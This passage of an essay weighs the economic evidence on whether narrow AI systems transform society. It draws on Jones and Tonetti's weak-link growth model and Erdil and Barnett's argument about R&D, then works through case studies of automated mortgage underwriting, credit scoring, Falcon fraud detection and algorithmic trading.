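Jones and Tonetti also used the weak-link model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. The results here are from the version they released in March 2026, and they warn that the numbers may change. In their model, an economy has a fixed set of tasks, and firms use people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they take over tasks from people.

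Their first result is that automating a task saves almost nothing at first, because a firm switches when a machine costs the same as a worker. The benefit comes later, because machines improve at the task faster than people do. A credit-scoring program that had only just matched a loan officer would be worth little at first, even if the change looked dramatic to the loan officer.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Over the same period, the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to 81%. Jones and Tonetti then considered what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra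 labour and equipment can't explain, would have disappeared. Between 1987 and 2017, stopping the spread of automation would have removed at least half of this growth in car manufacturing, retail and software, and at least a fifth in computer manufacturing.

If these figures are roughly right, they are the best evidence that breadth matters. Seventy years of rapid progress on the tasks of 1950 would have achieved rather little, because spending on those tasks would have dwindled while all the other tasks held back economic growth.

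The figures have a serious weakness, though. No official statistics measure the fraction of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade, a method they call their "heroic measurement". If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves little support for the argument. The results are less sensitive to the choice of σ, but at 0.1 the lost growth is at least 57% instead of 87%.

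### Two futures with weak links

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation also helps research. Better machines help people find new ideas, which lead to better machines, so growth speeds up. They run the model with two rates of machine progress.

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in business generally, growth would reach only about 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13% higher than with a constant growth rate. Whether people end up doing 3% of tasks forever or none would make almost no difference for 75 years.

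If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, which suggests that the model stops applying before then. Growth is fast even at the start of the scenario, at 4.2% a year, compared with an actual US rate of about 2%. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

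The results have changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 where they now use 0.3, and output in their baseline was 19% above the constant-growth path by 2060. They still conclude that growth accelerates slowly, at least in the scenario that continues past trends, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

Others argue that growth could be faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through tasks fast enough. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic responds to a version of the model whose fastest scenario has 13% growth by 2040. The critic expects at least 30% by then, and thinks robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. After that, shortages of energy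 and other physical inputs would limit growth, rather than human labour.

That is a bold forecast about robots, and it rests partly on the assumption that progress in mental tasks will carry over to physical ones. The critic agrees that growth takes off when machines do nearly everything the economy needs, but disagrees about when that will happen.

Neither side's argument requires a single machine that can do everything. The historical part of Jones and Tonetti's work mostly covers single-purpose machines, such as combine harvesters and spot-welding robots. They attribute most of the productivity growth since 1950 to these machines together, which supports the case for narrow technology as a whole. But in their model, no one machine could have produced that growth alone.

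### Is research an exception?

Scientific discovery looked like the most promising way for a narrow system to transform society. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against expecting too much from it. They were replying to the heads of leading AI companies, including Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect AI to benefit society largely through science.

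They concede that a technology that fully automated research and development, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, a very large increase for an economy growing at 2%. But they deny that research would be the most valuable use of such a technology, or the first job it could take over completely.

Their economic argument starts from US growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, of which total factor productivity contributed 0.8 points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to research paid for by private firms. Publicly funded research is much smaller but spreads its benefits more widely, and a separate estimate suggests that it contributed about another 0.2 points. Research therefore contributed about 0.4 points in total, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity but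 only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of the growth in output per hour came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

Automating ordinary work could add more to output than automating research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, and that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in research. Hulten's reasoning again implies that automating whatever people currently pay the most for would produce the most value.

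The other half of their case concerns what researchers do all day. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US survey of occupations that scores each task's importance out of 100, and judged whether a system could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic, mathematics and code. These are the five most important:

| Importance | Task | Is abstract reasoning enough? |
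|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides, parasites and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and its treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses and methods of making drugs | Yes |

Reasoning was enough for only six of the 14 tasks. Those six included writing papers and grant applications, which matter less to the job than outsiders might think. Erdil and Barnett conclude that a system would need to handle equipment, work with colleagues and manage long projects to replace a medical scientist. They also conclude that machines would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine by the time such a system existed.

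The labels are rough judgements, and some are debatable. Planning a study, for example, seems to be mostly reasoning, even if directing one is not. More importantly, the table is about replacing a scientist, and a narrow tool can be useful without replacing one. A microscope can't do any of the 14 tasks unaided, but medical research would be much worse without it.

Erdil and Barnett have a better answer to the case for tools. They point out that researchers have used software libraries and laboratory equipment to automate parts of their work for decades, yet progress has not sped up dramatically. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that research has weak links of its own. It probably does, but we would see the same record if discoveries were getting harder to make and new tools had kept research from slowing down. We can't observe what would have happened without the tools.

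### What cost shares leave out

All of these estimates begin with what people already pay for, which partly reflects what used to be possible. That is a problem when a machine does something nobody could do before. In 1970, genome assembly had a cost share of zero because nobody did it, so under Hulten's formula even an infinite improvement in it would have been worth nothing.

Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their set of tasks is fixed. They treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. Reading a genome might likewise be a new way to diagnose an illness or choose a bull. This approach works reasonably well when the old task is easy to name, but badly for products that create a new want. They also tried a version with new goods and report that it was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

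A task's cost share is also a poor guide to what an economy would lose if the task stopped. In the earlier example of a task with a 5% share and σ = 0.5, with all other inputs fixed, an infinite supply of the task would raise output by about 5%. Losing half of it would reduce output by about 5%, losing 90% by 31%, and losing 99% by 83%. People would rush to restore a task that had become so scarce, so the larger losses apply to the first weeks of a crisis, not the long run. Still, this asymmetry explains how fertiliser can be a small part of the world's spending while billions of people depend on it. A narrow system could likewise be indispensable without having made anyone much richer.

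Jones also concludes from this asymmetry that breaking one link can do a great deal of harm, even though automating one link does little good while the others hold the economy back. He gives the example of someone using a system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This gives Marcus's worry about unreliable automation a firmer economic basis. It also means that narrow systems may pose some of AI's dangers even if its benefits require broad ones.

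Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the figures for research may also be too low, because firms may spend little on research when others get most of the benefit, and the statistics may miss some of that benefit. But they argue that research is unlikely to explain most productivity growth, since productivity differs between places and periods for many other reasons. Even if research explained all of it, they say, published estimates would imply that a given percentage increase in research spending raises output only half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

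This reply is fair, but the figure of one-fifth still seems low. It counts new equipment as a separate source of growth, though someone had to invent that equipment before firms could buy it. In standard growth theory, firms keep adding equipment over the long run largely because better technology makes it worth having. "The spread of existing knowledge" also depends partly on research, where much of that knowledge began. Counting these contributions, research might account for closer to half of growth in output per hour. And a new treatment that gives patients ten more healthy years may be worth far more to them than anything it adds to GDP.

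### Breadth from narrow parts

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, proposed a different way to get breadth. Drexler thought advanced AI might consist of a large and growing collection of services, and that people were wrong to imagine it as a single agent with every skill. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another service's work, and some would help to develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a general intelligence could do, though no single service would have general goals or ability.

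Drexler's picture fits the economics well, because in the weak-link model machines only have to cover the tasks, and it doesn't matter how many machines there are. It fits the definition of a narrow system less well, because a collection of services that can produce a new service for any new task is as broad as a general intelligence, even if people prefer to regard it as a catalogue. Somebody, or something, also has to connect the services. If Demirer and colleagues are right about scattered steps, a catalogue with many gaps might be much less useful than the number of services in it suggests.

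So Drexler's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that transforming society requires one humanlike machine, but it doesn't support the view that a single skill is enough.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), by the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, also supports that view. They distinguish ordinary inventions from the "invention of a method of invention", an idea from Zvi Griliches's 1950s study of hybrid corn. Griliches noticed that hybrid corn was a breeding technique more than a single new crop. Seed companies could use it repeatedly to produce varieties suited to the soil and climate of different regions, so nearly all of its importance lay beyond the first variety it produced.

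Cockburn, Henderson and Stern suggested that deep learning might be a method of invention with uses across many sciences, and therefore also a general-purpose technology. They were more doubtful about robots and older rule-based AI, which had mostly served particular industrial uses. But a method of invention doesn't have to be general. Hybrid breeding had little use outside farming, but it changed farming because one technique led to a long series of results.

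This is probably the best economic argument for a narrow system. Even if a tool accounts for a tiny share of costs, the things people make with it may be significant and spread beyond one laboratory. Whether that happens depends on facts that no formula includes: how many useful results the tool produces, how many of them survive the later stages of development, and whether other people can build on them.

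### Four questions for the industries

Finance, genetics and chemistry all had single-task systems at work before March 2016. Four questions can separate the rival accounts of what those systems did:

1. **Which judgement did the system take over?** Lending money and scoring an applicant are different things, and the answer fixes both the size of the task and the work that still limits everything around it.
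2. **Who gained, and who lost?** A trader's profit may be another trader's loss, in which case an industry can change hands without producing anything more. Cheaper loans or better crops would be a gain for people outside the industry too.
3. **Could people have undone the change?** If they could have gone back at a tolerable cost, the system was at most disruptive. If they couldn't, it may have been narrowly transformative, however small its cost share.
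4. **Did the effects spread beyond the sector?** It isn't enough that outsiders paid a slightly lower price. The mark of a general-purpose technology is that people in other fields used it to invent things of their own.

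## Automated credit decisions and fraud detection

Lenders scored applicants for credit cards and other consumer loans for decades before they used the method for mortgages. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), scores had become common in mortgage lending only in the previous ten years. The change came late enough for people to record it in detail, and even to test scoring against the people it was replacing.

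### From a borrower's record to a decision

Logistic regression converts z, a weighted sum of facts about a borrower, into a probability of default. To find the weights, a statistician takes thousands of past loans and has a computer search for the weights that make the actual record of repayments and defaults most likely. Suppose the search gives these weights, which are invented:

z = −3.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments in two years) + 2.0 × (fraction of card limit in use) − 0.1 × (years in job)

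Three invented applicants would come out as follows:

| Applicant | Missed payments | Card limit in use | Years in job | z | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 50% | 4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Ben | 0 | 20% | 10 | −3.6 | 3% |
| Carla | 1 | 50% | 11 | −2.3 | 9% |

The cutoff depends on what a mistake costs. If the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on a default, it breaks even when the probability of default, p, is 10%, because 1,000 × (1 − p) then equals 9,000 × p. It therefore lends to Ben and Carla and refuses Ana. Carla has the same missed payment and card debt as Ana, but her seven extra years in one job bring her below the cutoff.

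Mortgage lenders found trade-offs of this kind hard to judge without a model. Before 1990, US underwriters, who decide whether a loan is safe enough to make, checked each application against fixed limits. Housing costs could normally take up to 28% of an applicant's income and all debt payments up to 36%. An application that met every limit was easy to approve, but when one figure was too high, the underwriter had to decide whether a large deposit or an excellent credit record made up for it.

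### Replacing the underwriter's judgement

Foote, Loewenstein and Willen describe in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* how several lenders first tried to copy this judgement with expert systems. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced one in 1993 after its developers studied how expert underwriters made decisions. Such systems were fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted their accuracy. The developers had not asked whether the underwriters were good at predicting default. Mortgage defaults are rare, so one underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn which combinations of facts made default more likely.

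Statistical models replaced the expert systems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had records of far more loans than any underwriter could remember. Freddie Mac found that borrowers who scored below 620 on FICO, the best-known American credit score, were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those who scored above 660. The ratio of debt payments to income, on which underwriters had relied heavily, predicted little. A plausible reason, given by Foote and colleagues, is that a borrower who loses a job can't pay, however affordable the payments seemed at the start.

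Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page worksheet, on which an underwriter added up risk points and passed any loan with 15 or fewer. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower with a 10% deposit gets 30 points because debt payments exceed half of income, but a FICO score above 790 subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. Another borrower with the same deposit and low debt payments fails with 17 points because of a FICO score of 640.

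Freddie Mac tested the worksheet during a dispute over about 1,000 mortgages it had bought from a major lender under a programme for people with modest incomes. Its investigators thought many of the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of the loans on the worksheet in a few hours. Underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. Each method passed about half of the loans, but the two sets of loans differed.

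John Straka published the results in 2000. Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as loans that passed, and their borrowers fell 30 days behind nine times as often. The underwriters' ratings did "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) ran the same group of loans through two versions of Loan Prospector, the software Freddie Mac developed from this work. The figures below come from Foote and colleagues and from Gates, Waldron and Zorn (*Automated Underwriting*, 2003), who reprint the results. A rate of 1 means that borrowers fell 90 days behind as often as the whole group did. The last two rates in the final column are averages calculated from the reprinted results.

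| Who or what judged the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency rate, accepted loans | Delinquency rate, rejected loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.1 |

The 2000 version accepted many more loans than the underwriters did, yet the borrowers it accepted fell behind on payments less often.

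The comparison is probably unfair to the underwriters, though. Someone at the original lender had already approved every loan, so the sample may have lacked the applications that any competent person would refuse. A second reviewer looking for the same faults would have had little left to find, whereas a statistical model could pick up faults that the first reviewer had missed. The loans also came from one lender and one programme, and Freddie Mac was judging its own product. The 2000 version may also have had the advantage of data on how loans from that period turned out. Even so, the underwriters couldn't tell good loans from bad in a six-month review, which reflects poorly on the old method.

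### Speed, cost and labour

Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector in 1995, and Fannie Mae released its rival, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time. A lender entered the details of an application, and an "accept" from Loan Prospector meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. A "caution" sent the application to a human underwriter.

Lenders were slow to adopt the two systems. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, report that fewer than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and one lender said the fees seemed to cancel out any saving. In earlier refinancing booms, lenders had to hire large numbers of underwriters, so software that could handle the easy cases became much more valuable when another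 boom arrived in 1998. By 2002, about two-thirds of US home mortgages went through one of the two systems or a lender's own, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

Estimates of the savings come mostly from Fannie Mae. In its 2002 study, retail lenders that used automated underwriting at first contact with a customer reported saving about $1,300 per loan (Inman News, *Lenders reap tech paybacks*, 2002). Gates and colleagues cite a Fannie Mae figure of up to $1,500. Both numbers could be too high, since Fannie Mae was selling one of the systems, but they are consistent with how widely lenders had adopted such systems by then.

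Automated underwriting made mortgage lending somewhat faster. Foote and colleagues find that lenders now process a refinancing about 10 business days faster than before 1995, but they find no such improvement for house purchases, where the closing date often depends on when people can move. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of Loan Prospector with similar lenders and found that purchases closed about four days sooner, while refusals came 11 days sooner. The software could assess a borrower in minutes, but underwriting was only one of several steps that caused delays.

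### A car lender before and after scoring

Scoring was more valuable to a lender with risky customers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Borrowers repaid fewer than 40% of its loans in full. Until June 2001, staff didn't look at applicants' credit histories, and everyone had to pay at least $600 up front. The company then began to score applicants and raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest.

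Einav and colleagues compared sales in 2000 with sales in the first year of scoring. Profit rose by more than $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000, but for different reasons at the two ends of the scale:

- Among high-risk applicants, the share who bought a car fell by more than half, from almost one in four. The default rate among those who did buy fell from 70% to 62%.
- Low-risk applicants bought about as often as before, but the company let them borrow more. Their cars cost the company $431 more on average, and it charged them $1,125 more, so nearly $700 of the increase was extra markup.

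The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the same time might have affected the result. The economy got worse, but the estimated gain was somewhat larger when Einav and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and house prices.

In the 2009 draft, they saw little sign that profits at different dealerships had become more alike. By the time they published *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), they had concluded that scoring did narrow the differences, perhaps because it replaced local knowledge that only some dealerships had.

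### Falcon and card fraud

A bank has to approve or refuse a card payment while the customer waits. In 1992 the San Diego company HNC Software introduced Falcon, which used a neural network to estimate how likely a payment was to be fraudulent. The company had helped develop the technology for the US Defense Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud*.

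Falcon builds a profile of how each cardholder normally spends. When a payment arrives, Falcon combines the profile with details of the payment and the merchant to give the bank a score before the bank authorises the payment.

A simple neural network of this general type resembles several logistic regressions that feed into another one. Each unit in a middle layer calculates its own weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A final unit does the same with the middle layer's results. During training, a computer compares the scores for past payments with what happened, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

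The middle layer helps because fraud often shows up in combinations of facts. A cardholder might often spend $900 at once and often travel, but a $900 purchase abroad an hour after buying petrol at home is suspicious. An ordinary regression adds a fixed amount to the score for each fact and accounts for a combination only if its designer included it, while a neural network can find combinations in the data.

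It needs more examples of fraud to do so than most banks have. Machine Learning Times describes how a small group of competing banks agreed to pool their records so that HNC could train Falcon on all of them.

Even a very good detector raises many false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, and that a system catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest payments. It will flag 800 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments, so only about one alert in seven will be correct. Someone has to sort them out. HNC therefore added a feature that gave analysts reasons for each score, as FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* explains. (Fair, Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, bought HNC in 2002 and now calls itself FICO.)

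Falcon spread quickly, and by the late 1990s 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. In 2001, HNC claimed that Falcon protected more than 400 million accounts, which generated 65% of all card transactions (BenefitsPRO, *major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers*, 2001). FICO now says Falcon protects more than 4 billion cards from over 10,000 institutions.

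The amount of fraud Falcon prevented is harder to estimate. FICO's *Infographic* gives US credit-card fraud losses of 18 cents per $100 spent in 1992 and about 5 cents in 2012. But banks introduced other defences during those 20 years, and nobody can observe what losses would have been without Falcon. The 1992 figure is also uncertain. Machine Learning Times reports that almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent that year, which is difficult to reconcile with losses of 0.18% unless the typical fraud was quite small or banks recovered much of the money.

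### How the default models failed

The models that predicted mortgage defaults well in the 1990s did badly in the 2000s. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) made between 1997 and 2000, then used it to predict defaults on later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew from year to year.

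They blamed a change in how lenders behaved. In securitization, a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors can check "hard" information, such as a credit score, but not "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant is about to lose a job. A lender that plans to sell a loan therefore gains little by gathering soft information.

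An invented example shows why this would ruin a model. A hundred applicants have the same credit score. A loan officer interviews them and turns away 20 whose jobs look insecure. Of the 80 who get loans, eight default, so a statistician builds a model that gives this score a 10% risk of default. Later, the lender starts selling its loans and stops interviewing. All 100 applicants get loans, and ten of the 20 with insecure jobs also default. The actual risk at this score is then 18%, but the model still gives 10%.

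Several findings fit this explanation. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) explained only 3% of the variation in loan interest rates in 1997 but almost 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much else. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small deposits or little documentation, for whom soft information should matter most. When Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise using only data from the earlier period, the errors averaged about zero.

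House prices also mattered, but the model was already predicting too few defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were still rising. When Rajan and colleagues updated the model as new loans came in and allowed for changes in local prices, about half of the error remained. Nobody can measure soft information directly, so part of that half could have another cause, such as more applicants lying about their incomes.

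This can be reconciled with Straka's finding that underwriters did no better than coin flips, because those underwriters were reviewing files on already-approved loans, whereas soft information comes mostly from dealing with the applicant. The early default models may have seemed to work without human judgment only because loan officers were still turning away people whose problems never appeared in the data.

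### Did automated underwriting feed the housing boom?

Foote and colleagues accept that the new systems changed lending in the 1990s. Loan Prospector sometimes approved borrowers whose debt payments took 72% of their income, twice the usual limit. But Foote and colleagues argue that looser standards did not cause the boom that ended in the 2008 crisis. If lenders had stopped caring about income, poorer borrowers' mortgages should have grown fastest. That is roughly what happened in the 1990s, but in the 2000s average new mortgages grew by similar proportions at all income levels. Foote and colleagues think lenders and people at every income level expected house prices to keep rising.

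Johnson and Tzur-Ilan dispute this by comparing lenders that used Loan Prospector with lenders that used Desktop Underwriter. Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly computerised Fannie Mae's old ones. Lenders tended to choose the system of the company that already bought most of their loans. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation.

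After lenders adopted Loan Prospector, the share of their loans worth over 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from 22%. The effect was no larger for poorer borrowers. In areas where the early Loan Prospector lenders had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher, house prices were about 1.8% higher by 1996. Prices in those areas had not been rising faster before, and similar lenders that had not adopted either system early showed no such effect.

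These results weaken Foote and colleagues' inference from borrowing patterns, because the new rules let people at all income levels borrow more. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also point out that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the systems immediately. Lenders actually adopted them gradually, which fits the rise in national prices better.

The national estimate is much less certain than the local one. In their 2026 revision, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the systems could have raised US house prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005, if later adopters had the same effect as early ones and local effects can be added up across the country. They warn that both assumptions are strong. The January 2025 version, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, made a less cautious claim, that the new standards could explain more than half of the growth in prices between 1993 and 2002.

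On this evidence, automated underwriting probably helped push up prices early in the boom, but that falls well short of showing that it caused the crash. Subprime lenders initially had little interest in either system. The models that failed investors caused harm in a different way, by making risky loans look safer than they were.

### Who gained, and could lenders go back?

The two mortgage systems are still central to American lending. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used them for about two-thirds of new US mortgages in 2023. They also raise a newer concern, that when many lenders use the same software, a change in its rules affects all of them at once. They find that house prices moved together more closely in counties whose lenders had adopted the same system, and warn that this could add to risk across the financial system. The effect was small, with the correlation in house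 prices rising by about one percentage point for a typical difference in shared use of Loan Prospector. The EU's AI Act focuses instead on individual applicants, classing systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

The systems took over one task, estimating the chance that a borrower would default or that a payment was fraudulent, and left the doubtful cases to people. Underwriters lost much of their routine work. Lenders gained from lower costs and better predictions, and some borrowers gained too. Gates and colleagues ran the same set of 2002 applications through successive versions of Loan Prospector, and the acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version. But Foote and colleagues find the clearest rise in home ownership among young people who had been to college, whose incomes were low but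 likely to grow. Higher house prices would have offset part of the benefit for anyone who hadn't yet bought.

Mortgage lenders could go back to manual underwriting. If Fannie Mae's figures are roughly right, this would cost them somewhat over $1,000 per loan, and it would also cause some delay and more bad decisions. That is tolerable for a purchase as large as a house, so automated underwriting is a clear case of disruption, though not of narrow transformation.

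Fraud detection comes closer to having transformed society, because no human could check payments as fast as the software does. Yet banks managed with fraud losses of 18 cents per $100 in 1992, and a return to that level would cost about 13 cents more per $100. The real cost would probably be higher, since criminals can now attack online payments, which hardly existed then.

HNC carried its methods into other industries. By the end of 2000, according to HNC Software, it had products for detecting fraud in workers' compensation, in the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and in telephone billing. These systems were built for each customer's own kind of fraud, so the technique spread mostly to other forms of the same task. Credit scoring affected people outside lending more directly, through house prices, even if they had never applied for a loan.

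## Algorithmic trading

In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealers' desks still handled most financial trades. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes the markets in shares, futures, currencies and government bonds as now almost entirely electronic. Unlike a credit-scoring program, which assesses borrowers one at a time, a trading program faces other programs that may respond to its orders within a fraction of a second. Automation has made trading cheaper, but it has also caused some spectacular failures.

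### Three kinds of program

A pension fund that wants 30,000 IBM shares will push up the price if it orders them all at once. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how such a fund might once have hired a floor broker at the New York Stock Exchange, who used his judgement to buy small amounts during the day. An execution program does the same job by splitting the order into small pieces and choosing the time, price and size of each.

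A simple model shows why splitting helps. Suppose that buying q shares at once temporarily raises the price by k × q, so that the purchase costs an extra kq². If a program buys X shares in n equal pieces, and the price recovers after each one, the extra cost is

n × k(X/n)² = kX²/n

If an order for 30,000 shares would raise the price by 30 cents, buying them all at once costs an extra $9,000, while buying them in 30 pieces costs an extra $300. But the price may rise for some other reason before the program finishes.

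Market-making programs offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and try to earn the difference. Dealers used to do this by hand.

The third kind of program predicts returns. One common strategy buys shares that have just fallen compared with similar shares and sells those that have just risen, expecting the gap to close. The predictions can be only slightly better than chance. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, former co-head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as putting the firm's success rate at 50.75%. If each bet wins or loses $1, the average profit is 1.5 cents per bet. The chance of being ahead is about 68% after 1,000 bets and about 93% after 10,000. These figures hold only if the bets are independent, which they turned out not to be in August 2007.

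Before 2016, execution and market-making programs mostly followed rules that people had written, with a few numbers estimated from past data, such as the usual trading volume at each time of day. Programs that predicted returns relied much more on learning from data, though often through ordinary regression. All three count as narrow AI in the broad sense because they took over judgements that trained people used to make, although the programs behind the worst failures were among the simplest.

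### Quoting and cancelling

An exchange keeps an electronic list of offers, the order book. A bid is an offer to buy and an ask is an offer to sell, and the gap between the best of each is the spread. The exchange fills the best-priced offers first and, when prices are equal, the earliest. One cycle of a market-making program might go like this, with invented prices:

1. The program estimates that a share is worth $50.00. It sends a bid of $49.99 and an ask of $50.01.
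2. Somebody sells it 300 shares at $49.99. It now holds shares that could lose value, so it replaces its quotes with a bid of $49.98 and an ask of $50.00, which makes it likelier that the next customer will buy.
3. In Chicago, the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index falls. The share usually moves with the index, so the program cuts its estimate to $49.90 and sends a message to cancel its old bid.
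4. Rival programs receive the same news and send orders to sell at $49.98. If the cancellation arrives first, the program simply posts new quotes around $49.90. If a rival's order arrives first, the market maker pays $49.98 for shares worth $49.90.

Traders call the last outcome sniping. An ordinary trade earns this market maker about 1 cent a share, while a snipe costs it 8 cents. If one trade in ten is a snipe, the other nine earn 9 cents and the market maker keeps 1. If one in eight is a snipe, it loses money and has to widen its spread, so ordinary investors pay more whenever they trade.

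Most quotes never lead to a trade. Hendershott and colleagues cite a Nasdaq executive who said customers had gone from sending one order per trade to as many as 50.

### Did it make trading cheaper?

Between 2001 and 2005, the number of electronic messages about a typical large NYSE share rose from about 35 a minute to about 250, and spreads narrowed. This doesn't prove that trading programs narrowed spreads, because cheaper trading might equally have attracted more programs.

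Hendershott and colleagues got around this problem by using a change in how the NYSE published prices. Until 2003, clerks typed in the best bid and ask for each share and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published a new price whenever the order book changed. This helped programs far more than people, who couldn't react that quickly. The exchange started with six large shares in January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest in late May. For several months, only some shares had autoquote, so the researchers could compare shares with and without it on the same days. Their study covered 1,082 shares.

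Message traffic for the most active shares rose by about 50% as autoquote arrived. Among the largest fifth of companies, the quoted spread narrowed by roughly a tenth. The cost that traders actually paid, measured from the midpoint between bid and ask, fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. That saving is tiny for a household but adds up for a pension fund that trades billions. The study found no reliable effect for small companies, possibly because most of them switched at the end, leaving few others for comparison.

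Market makers kept part of the gain. Their revenue per trade rose after autoquote, which surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected increased competition to reduce it. Market makers lost much less to better-informed traders because their programs could update old quotes in time, and these losses fell enough for spreads to narrow while revenue rose. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that competition was weak at first because few firms had good programs.

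Quotes also became more informative, according to the abstract of the 2011 version, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011). This evidence is strong because the NYSE chose the dates for reasons that had little to do with changes in trading costs, but it concerns the early programs. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the decline in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before the race for speed reached its height.

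### The race for speed

In 2010 a private company opened a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut message travel time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, trading firms had moved on to microwave towers and lasers. In 2015, Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of exchanges for this spending. An exchange that handles orders one at a time must process one firm's order first, even if many firms receive the same news at the same moment.

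Their main evidence came from a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500. Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that the two prices move together almost perfectly from minute to minute, but not from millisecond to millisecond, so a fast firm can profit from the gap. The typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 but remained just as profitable, so faster equipment changed who got the money without reducing the amount available.

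Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A market maker who took a few microseconds too long to cancel an outdated quote under continuous trading would usually still cancel it before the match, and snipers trying to trade against such quotes would have to compete by offering a better price.

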